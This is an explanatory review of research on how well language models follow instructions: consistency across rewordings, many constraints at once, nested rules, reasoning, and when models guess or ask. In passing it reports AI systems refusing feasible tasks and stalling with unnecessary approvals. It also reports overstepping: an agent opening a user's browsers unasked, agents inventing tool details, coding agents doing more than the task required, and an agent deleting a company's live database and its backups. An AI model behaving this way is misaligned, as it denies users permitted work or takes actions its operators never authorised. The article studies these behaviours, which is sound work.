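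Most of the errors had little to do with instructions, since 73% of wrong answers came from misreading an image. The top nine models had family scores of 83% to 97% on families without images and 64% to 89% on families with images. The scores without images are the better guide for something like the refund assistant.

Some text errors resemble failures to follow a prompt. In 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question, for example by giving the textbook answer to a riddle in which the researchers had changed a key detail. Small models sometimes made execution errors, working out the correct result step by step and then writing down a different one.

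Failures hardly clustered within families, unlike in IFEval++. Gemini 4 Carbon's family score was 80.5%, close to the 77.4% it would have scored if its failures on the four questions had been independent. When one of the top 12 models failed in a family, it usually failed only one of the four questions. Question selection may explain part of the difference from IFEval++. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier group had failed, which removed the easiest ones. IFEval++ probably has a wider mix of easy and hard cases, and failures cluster in the hard ones.

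However, different models often failed the same question. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant accounted for 78 failed answers, compared with 11 for the other three questions combined. A change that looks harmless to people can evidently make a question harder for models from several companies, so switching vendors may not help.

Recent releases do not show consistency falling further behind accuracy. GPT-6 Astra got 3.2% of answers wrong and fell 16.6 points short of a perfect family score. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 2.2% wrong and fell 7.6 points short, so consistency improved proportionally more than accuracy. Between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, the error rate and the family-score shortfall both roughly halved. Each family score has a margin of error of about four to eight points because there are only 136 families.

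These results come from the highest reasoning setting tested for each model. On its low setting, GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy fell by only 2.9 points, to 94.9%, but its family score fell from 92.4% to 74.3%. A developer who chooses a cheaper setting after checking only average accuracy could miss this larger drop.

The test exaggerates how often models fail in everyday use, because its questions were chosen to trip them up. People working without tools answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but nobody measured how consistent they were across variants.

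### Where sensitivity comes from, and whether training removes it

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, look for the cause in how models represent text internally. A neural network converts its input into a list of numbers and transforms that list layer by layer. In a network that classifies images, the lists for pictures of the same kind of object tend to move closer together, which makes it easier to give them the same label. Liu and Chu found that in language models, prompts with the same meaning move further apart. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between two such prompts grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last.

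They connect this distance to the model's output with an approximate upper limit:

$$|\Delta \log \pi| \lesssim \lVert \nabla_h \log \pi \rVert \cdot \lVert \Delta h \rVert.$$

The left side is how much rewording changes the log probability of the correct next piece of text. On the right, $\lVert \Delta h \rVert$ is the distance between the two internal representations, and the other factor is how strongly the log probability responds to small changes in them. The two prompts must produce nearly the same output if the distance is close to zero, but their outputs may or may not differ if it is large. Liu and Chu conclude that a model has to learn each wording more or less separately, with no guarantee that it learns them all equally well.

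The approximation holds only for small distances, so it is least reliable in the later layers, where the prompts are far apart. Liu and Chu also forced the distance to zero at a chosen layer, and sensitivity fell. This supports their explanation, although we would expect outputs to become more alike once the difference between the prompts is removed. Their largest model had 4 billion parameters, so the finding may not apply to current commercial models.

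Sadrieh asks a different question, which is whether some wordings are simply bad or whether the best wording depends on the case. The thesis compares two spreads:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\text{spread between the average scores of the wordings}}{\text{average spread within a single case}}.$$

If the same wording is best in every case and another is always worst, ρ is 0. In the refund example, Model A's failures are all on one case, and no wording does better than the first on any case. Its average spread within a case and the spread between its wordings' averages are both 33 points, so ρ is 0. Model B fails on a different wording in each case. Its spread within each case is 100 points, but its wordings' averages differ by only 33, so ρ is 67%.

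In Sadrieh's tests of four small models on 11 sets of questions, ρ averaged 54%. It was above 70% for some tasks, such as judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. This limits what a developer can gain by picking the wording with the best average, because that wording will still be the wrong choice for some cases.

An obvious remedy is to train a model on many wordings of each request, but Sadrieh found that the effects of different wordings partly cancel out. Each training example pushes every parameter of the model up or down a little. For 57% of the parameters in Llama 3.2 1B, at least two wordings of the same request pushed in opposite directions, and averaging the pushes weakened them by about a fifth.

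Sadrieh therefore developed a method called Prompt-TIES. For each parameter, it discards the smallest proposed changes, determines whether the increases or decreases are larger in total, and averages only the changes in that direction. In the two smallest models, this nearly halved the variation between wordings, with little loss of overall accuracy. The advantage disappeared in the two 8-billion-parameter models, where Sadrieh trained only a small set of added parameters to save computation. The method also barely improved results for wordings that worked badly in every case.

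Mixing the different wordings at random during training gave the highest accuracy in three of the four models, but did not reduce the variation. Sadrieh also tested an existing method, CoIN, which makes a model's internal representations of same-meaning prompts more similar. The simpler approaches always matched or beat CoIN, even though Liu and Chu's explanation suggests that it should work well. One possible reason is that CoIN aligns representations from the end of the answer, not the end of the prompt.

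Greater consistency is also not always an improvement. Sadrieh picked six questions on which Llama 3.2 1B had been especially inconsistent after ordinary training on mixed wordings. After training with Prompt-TIES, the model gave the same answer to every wording of four of them, but one of those four answers was wrong.

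## Do models fail less often as instructions pile up?

Prompts in real applications tend to contain many instructions, and a reply that satisfies nearly all of them can still be wrong. Suppose every reply from the shop's assistant must obey 20 instructions, and the model follows each one 98% of the time. If failures are independent, so that breaking one instruction makes breaking another neither more nor less likely, the chance of obeying all 20 is

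$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67.$$

If a model follows each of 20 instructions 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, about 33% of its replies break at least one instruction. Raising the rate to 99.5% cuts that share to about 10%. The error rate per instruction falls to a quarter of what it was, and the share of faulty replies falls almost as much.

The same fourfold cut in the error rate looks much smaller with a weaker model. If its success rate per instruction rises from 80% to 95%, the share of faulty replies falls only from 99% to 64%. Someone who counts only flawless replies will therefore see little progress while errors are common and rapid progress once they are rare. As with IFEval++, full success can lag behind average scores simply because the success rates for each instruction are multiplied together.

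Instructions also differ in difficulty. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) lists how often GPT-4o obeyed each of six coding-style rules on its own. It always added the licence notice, indented correctly and described its functions, and it wrote comparisons in the required form 99.2% of the time. But it obeyed the rule on line length only 86.8% of the time and the rule on variable-name length only 79.4%. Multiplying the six rates gives 68%, and leaving out the last two gives 99%. A developer with these six rules would gain far more from getting the model to follow those two more often than from deleting any of the others.

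A long system prompt can also make the problem look worse than it is, because many of its instructions apply only in some situations. For example, an instruction about refunds hardly matters when a customer asks about opening hours.

### Are the failures independent?

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested whether failures on different constraints tend to occur together. Fifteen models wrote short texts under 1 to 12 constraints, drawn from 36 kinds such as "exactly three paragraphs" or "no letter e", and code checked every constraint. For each pair of constraints, Vasileva calculated φ, a correlation that is 0 when two failures are unrelated and 1 when they always occur together. The average was 0.067. The highest values, around 0.5, were for pairs that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, an acrostic needs a certain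 number of sentences, so a model that writes too few breaks both the acrostic rule and any rule about the sentence count.

Specific constraints therefore rarely got in each other's way, but each one became harder as the total grew. With k constraints in the prompt, the average pass rate for a single constraint was close to

$$72.0\% \times 0.922^{\,k-1}.$$

With eight constraints, models met each one about 41% of the time and met all eight in 5.7% of prompts.

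If every model had a 41% chance of meeting each of eight constraints, it would meet all eight less than 0.1% of the time. The observed rate is higher mostly because it averages over unequal models. GPT-5.5, for example, still met each of eight constraints 80% of the time. But failures also cluster within a single model. With five constraints, Claude Opus 4.7 met 80.2% of them. If its failures were independent, it would have met all five 33% of the time, but it did so at least half the time. One reason is that some answers fail as a whole. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro, for example, refused to try in about half of their failures, even though the prompts were possible to satisfy. Multiplying the success rates for individual constraints is therefore a useful approximation, but it somewhat underestimates how often models meet all of them.

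Compliance fell most for constraints that a model has to track throughout the text. Models always wrote the required number of sentences when that was the only instruction, but their average across all the numbers of instructions tested was 54%. They avoided a particular word 98% of the time when that was the only instruction, and 90% of the time on average. A model can avoid a word one choice at a time, but the sentence count depends on the whole text.

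Vasileva also tested three remedies, each on three models. Telling the model to plan first made no consistent difference. Having it check and revise its answer let it handle one or two more constraints, as did keeping the best of five attempts. Keeping the best of five gave only about two fifths of the gain expected if the attempts were independent, because a model tended to repeat the same mistake.

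### From one constraint to thousands

Zhou and colleagues released IFEval in 2023, with one to three constraints of 25 possible kinds in each prompt. By July 2026, Mao and Chen had described it in *IFHierBench* as nearly saturated, since even some models with fewer than 10 billion parameters score above 80%. GPT-5 scores 95.9% on the original prompts, which leaves little room to measure further progress.

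Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, raised the number of instructions to 500. They asked 20 models to write a business report containing a list of required words. The best model included 68% of the 500. Performance declined in three ways as the list grew. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost perfect up to 150 words or more and then got worse, GPT-4.1 declined steadily, and GPT-4o dropped early. Newer models did not always do better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet included 52.7% of the 500 words, while the later Claude Opus 4 included only 44.6%.

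In May 2026, the software company Arize repeated the test. According to Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, three of the original models scored within about 10 points of their earlier results, so the test had not become easier. Newer models included all 500 words. When Arize lengthened the list, DeepSeek V4 Pro began to leave words out at around 750, while GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from a dip at 4,000.

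The failures had changed too. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and wrote that the request was impractical. Gemini 3.1 Pro, given more than 5,000 words, could use all of its output allowance on reasoning and write almost no report. Claude Opus 4.7 refused lists that contained combinations such as "anthrax" and "cyanide", so Arize removed dangerous-sounding words and retried many times. The curve for Opus 4.7 therefore includes only the attempts that produced a report.

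Arize sells tools for monitoring AI applications, but its main finding is easy to check because it released its code and data. The conclusion that developers can now write prompts with 2,000 instructions is less well supported. A model that is 99% accurate on 5,000 words still omits 50, which may not matter in a word list but would in a set of refund rules. Arize also acknowledges that including words is only a proxy for following other instructions.

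The word-list test is probably a generous proxy, because in Vasileva's test the same GPT-5.5 broke at least one constraint in more than half of the prompts with seven constraints. A model can work through a word list one item at a time, and a word stays included once it is in the text. Many of Vasileva's constraints apply to every sentence, so a model can still break them in the last one. Most system prompts probably fall between these two extremes.

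The number of instructions a model can handle also depends on the standard of success. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, with rules that each required it to replace one word with another in a meaningless text. The model made 95% of the replacements correctly with up to 37 or 38 rules. At that rate, if errors are independent, a text with 37 replacements would be free of mistakes only 15% of the time. Kutomanov also describes a 2026 study by Eliav, who gave five models between 10 and 160 rules. By 80 rules, almost every answer broke at least one, regardless of the list's format or position in the prompt.

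### Sections, nested rules and conversations

Three tests from 2026 are meant to resemble real requests more closely. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models to write documents on a given topic, usually with an outline and constraints on particular sections. For example, one section might have to be in German and contain the word "tournament" at least three times. Code checked some constraints and a language model judged the rest.

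On short documents, GPT-5.5's score fell from 0.97 with the fewest constraints to 0.93 with the most, while the much smaller GPT-5 nano's score fell from 0.71 to 0.47. The score is the weighted share of constraints met, not the share of documents that met every constraint. In a document with 80 equally weighted constraints, the most in the test, a score of 0.93 would mean five or six were unmet.

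The study also measured whether constraints in one section make another section worse. It compared sections with the same number of constraints as constraints on the rest of the document increased in steps. Each step lowered the section's score by 5.5% for GPT-5 nano, 1.5% for GPT-5.5, and only 0.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and the open model Kimi K3. This supports the view that errors shrink as models improve, since the stronger models' scores fell much less when constraints were added elsewhere.

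That advantage disappeared when there was no outline and every constraint applied to the whole document. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5 nano both averaged 0.71 on these prompts, even though the prompts contained far fewer constraints. Goldstein and colleagues found that the number of constraints did not explain the drop. The scores are also uncertain because the judge agreed only moderately with human raters (an F1 score of 0.73, where 1 is perfect).

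Mao and Chen tested seven models on instructions nested inside one another. For example, a prompt might require a report with three sections, two subsections in the first section, and a single sentence in one of those subsections. They used 150 prompts at each of four nesting depths. The table shows how often the three best models satisfied every constraint.

| Model | No nesting | One level | Two levels | Three levels |
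|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.7% | 49.3% | 43.3% | 35.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.7% | 42.0% | 28.0% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.7% | 38.0% | 14.0% | 6.0% |

Nesting is common in practice. Mao and Chen examined 606 prompt templates that specify a structured output format, all from public software projects, and found that 68% had at least one nested level. Only 4% had three or more, so the middle columns matter most to developers.

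The steep fall at the first level does not show that nesting alone is difficult, because nested prompts also contain more constraints and a single mistake can fail many of them. If the checking program cannot find a section, it fails everything that should have been inside it. GPT-5.5 passed at least 82% of the checks on each of the five hardest kinds of constraint but only 65.3% of constraints overall, so a faulty outer structure probably caused many of its failures. The score exaggerates how serious such a fault is unless another program has to read the output.

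In the third test, *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) spread requirements over a conversation and scored only the last reply, which had to satisfy all of them. One part has one to three constraints per conversation that code can check, such as placing a keyword at an exact position. The other has a median of six rubric items, such as keeping a tour guide persona. Language models judged most of these items. On average, 14 models met 37.5% of the checkable constraints and 90.6% of the rubric items.

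Models fully passed 33.4% of checkable tasks with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. The pass rate for individual constraints stayed roughly level, between 33.4% and 40.1%, whereas in Vasileva's test it fell as constraints accumulated. A maximum of three constraints may have been too few to show that decline.

In conversations of four to ten user messages, models met constraints from the first message as often as those from the last. This may not hold in much longer conversations. SEQUOR, a 2026 test that Kutomanov also reviews, extended conversations to 50 messages, and compliance with even a single constraint fell by more than 11% between the first message and the last.

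The rubric items look more like the contents of an ordinary system prompt. The success rate on individual items is high, but the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, still missed at least one item in 23.5% of tasks. It had an advantage because it had written the rubric tasks, Xu and colleagues had kept only those it could solve within eight attempts, and it was one of the three judges. The judges ranked the models almost identically, but replacing one judge with another changed a model's score by about seven points on average.

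Newer releases have overtaken the leading models from all these studies. Artificial Analysis (2026), which compares models independently, lists GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon among the November releases, and Anthropic now offers Claude Fable 5.2.

| Study | Main closed models tested | Main open models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Mao and Chen, July | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2.5, Qwen 3.6, Gemma 4 |
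| Vasileva, August | GPT-5.2 to 5.5, Claude 4.5 to 4.7, Gemini 3.1, Grok 4.1 | Llama 3.1 and 4, Qwen 3, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 |
| Goldstein and colleagues, October | GPT-5 nano, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8 |
| Xu and colleagues, November | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Qwen 3 to 3.6, Gemma 4, GPT-OSS 120B |

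### Why new tests keep producing low scores

GPT-3.5 Turbo passed 61.6% of IFEval's prompts, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro passed only 48.4% of ComplexIF's checkable tasks. The newer model scored lower because its test is harder, not because models have become worse at following instructions. Test builders choose the tasks, and they have little reason to publish a test that every model passes.

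Xu and colleagues say they built ComplexIF because leading models score near perfect on older tests. They took its checkable constraints from IFBench, a successor to IFEval with unfamiliar kinds of constraint. After they removed tasks that a strong model could not solve, most of the remaining tasks had a single constraint and a few kinds dominated, so they dropped some tasks to even out the mix. These choices are sensible for telling models apart, but each one affects the average score. The 37.5% is therefore weak evidence of how often models fail in use and no evidence of whether they are improving.

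Vasileva's study runs the same test on successive models from two vendors, which is the only way to show a trend. The last column of the table below shows the smallest number of constraints at which each model met all of them less than half the time.

| Model | Success with one constraint | Success on each of eight | Full success falls below half at |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 68.4% | 23.3% | 2 constraints |
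| GPT-5.4 Pro | 77.6% | 24.5% | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 80.2% | 7 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | 45.9% | 2 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 80.3% | 50.2% | 3 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 78.9% | 66.3% | 6 |

The improvement was fast. Epoch AI, which tracks model releases, dates GPT-5.2 Pro to December 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro to April 2026. All six models came out before Vasileva's study, so their makers could not have trained them on this test. The results for OpenAI's models also fit the arithmetic, since the rate of full success barely changed until errors on single constraints became rare, and then it rose quickly.

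However, some of the gain has little to do with following instructions. Refusals made up 17% of GPT-5.5's failures on tasks that were possible to complete, compared with about half for its two predecessors. Claude 4.7 Opus ranked tenth with an output limit of 4,096 tokens (pieces of text) and second with a limit of 16,384. It also did better per constraint when given three (84.8%) than when given one, which suggests that something other than difficulty caused some of its failures. The comparison also mixes models from different price tiers, such as Sonnet and Opus.

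Results on IFBench are less even. Ai2 (2026), the research institute that created the benchmark, reports scores that Artificial Analysis measured in May. Grok 4.20 led with 82.9%, and GPT-5.5 scored 75.9%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 73.9%. Three Claude models scored between 54% and 59%, although one of them, Claude Opus 4.7, ranked near the top in general ability. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that instruction following rarely improves as a by-product of training for coding and tool use, which is where the companies invest most. If so, developers cannot assume that the most capable model follows instructions best.

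A low score on a new test can hide progress, but a rising score on an old public test may exaggerate it, because companies can train for a fixed test. Vasileva notes that models had become too closely fitted to IFEval's 25 kinds of constraint, which is why IFBench uses others.

### Does more reasoning help?

Early evidence suggested that training models to reason made them worse at following instructions. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 open reasoning models on 420 mathematics problems with one to three added constraints, such as avoiding commas. The best model, Qwen3-14B, satisfied all the constraints in 50.7% of cases. Reasoning models also scored lower on IFEval than ordinary models built from the same base. Compliance fell as the reasoning grew longer, perhaps because more text separated the instruction from the answer. Forcing models to reason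 more briefly improved their compliance but made them worse at mathematics.

Qwen3-14B also solved fewer of the math problems with the constraints (64.3%) than without them (71.4%), so an extra formatting rule can lower the quality of an answer even when the model obeys it.

Newer results mostly suggest the opposite. When Xu and colleagues switched reasoning on in Qwen3.5 27B, the share of checkable tasks it passed rose from 22.3% to 37.6%. GPT-OSS 120B improved from 12.7% at its lowest reasoning setting to 23.1% at its highest. Increasing model size helped less than either change, as going from the 4-billion-parameter to the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 without reasoning added about seven points.

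The two studies partly measure different things. Fu and colleagues mainly compared models with different training, and training that rewards only correct mathematical answers does not reward a model for obeying an instruction to avoid commas. Xu and colleagues compared the same model with and without reasoning, which is the choice a developer has. Reasoning lets a model plan around the constraints and check a draft before it replies. Mao and Chen found signs of such planning in the reasoning of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which tended to finish one branch of nested instructions before starting the next.

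Extra reasoning makes responses longer and slower. Qwen3.5's output grew from about 700 tokens to more than 5,000. In the keyword test by Jaroslawicz and colleagues, o3 took 26 seconds with 10 keywords and 220 seconds with 250, which is far too long for a customer waiting in a chat. If an application limits output length, long reasoning can also leave no room for the answer.

### Instructions that go against training

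Some instructions fail even when given alone, because following them means not doing something the model's training encouraged. Anthropic's developer guide *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* warns that at "high" effort and above, the model thinks before almost every reply, even to a greeting. Anthropic tried instructing it to answer directly without deliberating, but this did not stop it from thinking at medium effort or above. The guide recommends lowering the effort setting instead.

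The same guide tells developers to control the length and tone of replies through the prompt, because the effort setting barely affects length. Fable 5.2 can therefore follow instructions about its reply while ignoring an instruction about how to produce it.

Older open models showed a similar weakness. *ReasonIF* (2025) tested models including GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 on instructions about the reasoning itself, such as its language or length. Even the best model complied in fewer than 25% of cases, and compliance fell further on harder problems. A likely reason is that training usually scores the final answer, so models get little practice at following instructions about their reasoning.

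A lack of training may also explain some ordinary failures. The hardest requirement in Mao and Chen's test was an exact number of characters, which the seven models met 53.5% of the time, compared with 67.3% for an exact number of words. Mao and Chen suggest that models have had less training on character counts because IFEval checks word counts but not character counts.

These are mostly execution errors, so rewording is unlikely to help much. A single such instruction can limit how often a model follows the whole prompt. If a model follows 19 instructions 99.5% of the time each and the twentieth only 25% of the time, it follows all 20 in about 23% of replies. The developer has to enforce that instruction outside the prompt, with a setting or code, or do without it.

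## Does following the text mean doing what was meant?

A model that never made an execution error could still disappoint its developer, because prompts leave things out. When the model meets a gap, it can apply the words literally, act on their apparent purpose, or ask someone.

The refund assistant's original line, "Refund orders under 30 days old", leaves a gap for the customer whose parcel took 25 days to arrive. A literal model refuses a refund on day 31. A model that infers the purpose may grant it, reasoning that the refund period exists so that people can try the product. A model that asks for clarification refers the case to the shop's staff rather than the customer, who doesn't know what the developer intended and wants the refund.

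This developer meant to count from delivery. Another shop might write the same line and mean the order date, perhaps because its supplier accepts returns for only 30 days after the order. The model receives the same text in both cases. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs a shop $40 in lost business, a wrongful refund costs $60, and asking staff costs $5. If p is the probability that the developer meant delivery, refusing under the literal reading costs 40p dollars on average, and refunding costs 60(1 − p) dollars.

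| Chance that the developer meant delivery | Apply the text literally | Assume delivery counts | Ask staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2 | $57 | $5 |
| 50% | $20 | $30 | $5 |
| 95% | $38 | $3 | $5 |

With these invented costs, asking is cheapest when p is between 12.5% and about 92%. If a question cost more than $24, say because no staff are on duty at night, asking would never be the cheapest policy. The calculation also assumes that the model estimates p sensibly, since an overconfident model will guess when it should ask.

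One advantage of literal errors is that they repeat. The literal assistant refuses to pay for any late parcel, so a few complaints reveal the pattern. An assistant that guesses what was meant may pay for one late parcel and refuse to pay for the next.

### How the makers describe their models

In 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-4.1 as a model that infers less about what users mean than its predecessors did. The same year, Anthropic released the Claude 4 models, which it had trained to follow instructions more precisely. It told customers who liked the "above and beyond" behaviour of earlier Claude models that they might now have to request it.

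Several models from 2026 fit the same description. GPT-5.5 interprets prompts "in a literal and thorough manner", according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5*. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, that model does not carry an instruction over from one item to another or infer requests that nobody made, so a developer who wants every section formatted like the first has to say so. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5* describes that model in almost the same words. Both Claude models are most literal at low effort settings, where they think less before answering.

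Anthropic presents this as an advantage for carefully tuned prompts and for jobs such as extracting data into a fixed format. But it can cause problems when a prompt asks for more restraint than the developer wants. For example, some developers tell a model that reviews code to "only report high-severity issues". Suppose a program contains ten bugs, three of them serious. An older model that follows the instruction loosely might report seven. A model that follows it more closely finds all ten but reports only the three serious ones. Anthropic warns that developers may mistake this for a decline in ability, because recall, the share of real bugs that the model reports, has fallen. If the developer was happy with seven, the prompt already contained a specification error, which was hidden because the older model didn't fully follow the instruction. Anthropic gives no figures for how often this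 happens.

Later models were less literal. In *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic writes that Fable 5 handles ambiguous requests well, but warns that it occasionally does things nobody asked for, such as drafting an email or making backup copies of code. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes a more striking case in *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*. Willison showed Fable 5 a screenshot with an unwanted scroll bar, told it to look for the cause in the software's dependencies (the outside code it relies on), and walked away. A few minutes later, the model was opening windows in Willison's own browsers to investigate. Willison hadn't mentioned browsers, but testing the page in one served the purpose of the request.

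According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra fills routine gaps from context but is more likely than earlier models to ask a question when the answer could materially change the result. It may therefore stop when the user expected it to make a reasonable assumption and continue. GPT-6.2 Astra can also stall while waiting for confirmation. Anthropic lists similar problems with Claude Fable 5.2, including agents that ask for unnecessary approvals or hold back routine work.

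### A trend or a setting?

These descriptions don't form a single trend. Models from both companies first became more literal, but then Anthropic's became readier to act while OpenAI's became readier to ask. The guides are rough evidence, since each mostly compares a model with the same company's earlier ones, concentrates on behaviour that customers often need to adjust, and gives no rates. Anthropic's general guide, *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Fable 5.2, still advises developers to request extra work explicitly rather than rely on the model to infer it.

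Both companies treat the behaviour as something a developer can adjust. OpenAI supplies text that makes GPT-6 ask fewer questions before acting. Its sample prompt for GPT-5.5 tells the model to ask only when missing information would materially change the answer or create meaningful risk. For GPT-6.2, it suggests telling the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and state them.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, measured something close to this setting. They used two quantities from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people decide whether they have noticed a faint signal. *Sensitivity*, d′, is how well a model distinguishes situations that call for action from situations that don't. The *criterion*, c, is how reluctant it is to act. If H is the share of cases in which a model acts when it should, and F the share in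 which it acts when it shouldn't, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(z(H) + z(F)\bigr),$$

where z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1.

Suppose one refund assistant decides without asking staff in 84% of clear cases and 16% of unclear ones, while another does so in 50% of clear cases and 2% of unclear ones. Both have a sensitivity of about 2, so they tell clear cases from unclear ones equally well. But the second has a stricter criterion, about 1 compared with 0 for the first, so it asks staff unnecessarily about half of the clear cases.

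The researchers tested 44 open models on questions about physical situations, such as whether to use a humidifier in a very dry room or a dangerously wet one. They estimated the same two quantities, sensitivity and criterion, from how each model's answers changed with the strength of the evidence. Sensitivity generally rose with size within a family of models. The criterion depended much more on the particular release. Of two versions of Mistral Small, both with 24 billion parameters, one was too reluctant to act and the other too ready. The researchers could also change a model's criterion through further training without significantly changing its sensitivity.

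Deciding whether a room needs a humidifier is much simpler than questioning a refund policy, and most of the models ran with reasoning switched off. A model's criterion on this test also did not consistently predict its criterion on other tests. Still, the results suggest that models will recognise unclear cases more reliably as they improve, while their readiness to act on a guess is largely a choice that their developer can reverse in the next release.

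### How good are the guesses?

Inferring a purpose helps only if the model infers it correctly. The fullest evidence is still the study by Yang and colleagues. Each test prompt stated 10 of a task's 20 requirements, and the researchers checked the output for all 20, using code or a language model that agreed with human raters 95.6% of the time. Models reliably met an unstated requirement in 41.1% of cases. Leaving a requirement out of the prompt lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6% on average, and by 93.1% in the worst case.

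Models did best on unstated format requirements, such as opening with a summary, and reliably met 70.7% of them. This is probably because most users want the same formatting and developers train models to provide it. Models did far worse on conditional requirements like the one about late parcels.

The list of requirements may make the models look better than they are, because GPT-4o proposed or extracted the candidates before people chose the ones that mattered. A requirement that a language model can think of is presumably easier for a language model to guess than one that only a shop owner knows.

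The guesses were also fragile. The rate at which a model met an unstated requirement varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 8.9 points, more than twice the figure for stated requirements. When the researchers controlled for conflicts between requirements, the standard deviations were 7.9 points for unstated requirements and 0.8 for stated ones. An AI travel adviser might therefore stop mentioning visas after its developer edits an unrelated line of the prompt. When the model changed, drops of more than 20% were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones.

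Stating every requirement in the prompt was not a reliable remedy. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when the prompt stated it alone. With 19 requirements in the prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0% of them and Llama-3.3-70B met 79.7%. These are averages for individual requirements, so each one became harder to meet, on average, when stated alongside the others, as in Vasileva's test. A few requirements conflicted, as when making a product description easy to skim interfered with other formatting rules. Others failed for no visible reason, such as using analogies and examples, where GPT-4o's success fell by 81.3%.

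This last finding is probably the most outdated, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models can follow far longer lists of instructions. A developer using a current model can state more requirements, but the added capacity doesn't help with requirements the developer never thought of.

### Do models ask when they should?

Models differ greatly in how often they ask the user for missing information. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models on simulated office tasks that left out information, and gave them a tool for asking the user questions. Over 100 sessions each, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they did ask, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through the work and Claude's came 50% of the way through, by which time an agent may already have built on a wrong guess. A session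 without questions is not always a failure, because an agent can sometimes find the missing fact by itself.

But wrong guesses are common. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and two smaller open models on ambiguous queries, without telling them that the queries were ambiguous. A simulated user could answer questions for up to ten turns. The models rarely asked irrelevant questions, but they tended to answer immediately and often assumed the wrong meaning. On one of the test sets, NvBench 2.0, most conversations contained at least one wrong assumption. In studies summarised in *AgentAbstain* (2026), ten other models asked too few questions, and the problem grew as conversations went on. The studies also found that when agents lacked a detail needed to use a tool, they tended to invent it.

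Failure to notice ambiguity explains only some of this. According to OpenAI, models are very good at pointing out the ambiguous parts of a prompt when told to. By default, they seem to answer the query instead.

Guessing is more dangerous when the model can delete things. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode on 69 kinds of maintenance work, such as removing old branches of code or rolling back a release. Each task came in 32 versions, which differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to a shared system. The files, the tools and the correct action stayed the same, so any difference in behaviour came from the wording. A program compared the system before and after to see what the agent had changed.

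Across five combinations of agent and model, the agent changed the wrong thing, did more than the task required, or both in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted. Vague references such as "the old one" increased wrong-target errors the most. Agents were almost as willing to act when cues indicated that a mistake would be widespread and irreversible.

Only two of the 32 versions state both the action and the target in full, so these figures come from agents with vague instructions and are weak evidence of everyday failure rates. The agents also ran without anyone approving individual commands. But Ji and colleagues describe a real incident from 2026 with the same pattern. An agent was reportedly working on a test system at the car-rental software company PocketOS, and its instructions did not confine it to that system. It deleted the company's live database and the backups.

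Requiring approval for every step would prevent some of this, but people get used to approving. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users of Claude Code accept 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests may well have been fine, which would give users little reason to read the next one carefully.

Telling a model to ask has its own drawback. In the experiments of Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, models that relied on prompting alone either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. The researchers therefore trained models with two rewards. One depends on whether the query really was ambiguous, which teaches the model when to ask. The other measures how much the user's reply helped:

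$$\text{gain} = \log p(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{with the reply}) - \log p(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{without it}),$$

where a separate, unchanging model supplies the probabilities. Suppose that model gives "refund" a 50% chance of being correct. If the assistant asks the staff whether the 30 days run from delivery, and their reply raises the probability to 95%, the gain is log(0.95/0.50), or about 0.64. If it asks "Can you tell me more?" and the reply changes nothing, the gain is zero.

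This method needs training examples with a known correct answer and a label for whether the query is ambiguous. Researchers can write both for general questions, but to write them for one shop's unwritten policy, the developer would first have to notice that the prompt doesn't cover it, and could then fix the prompt instead.

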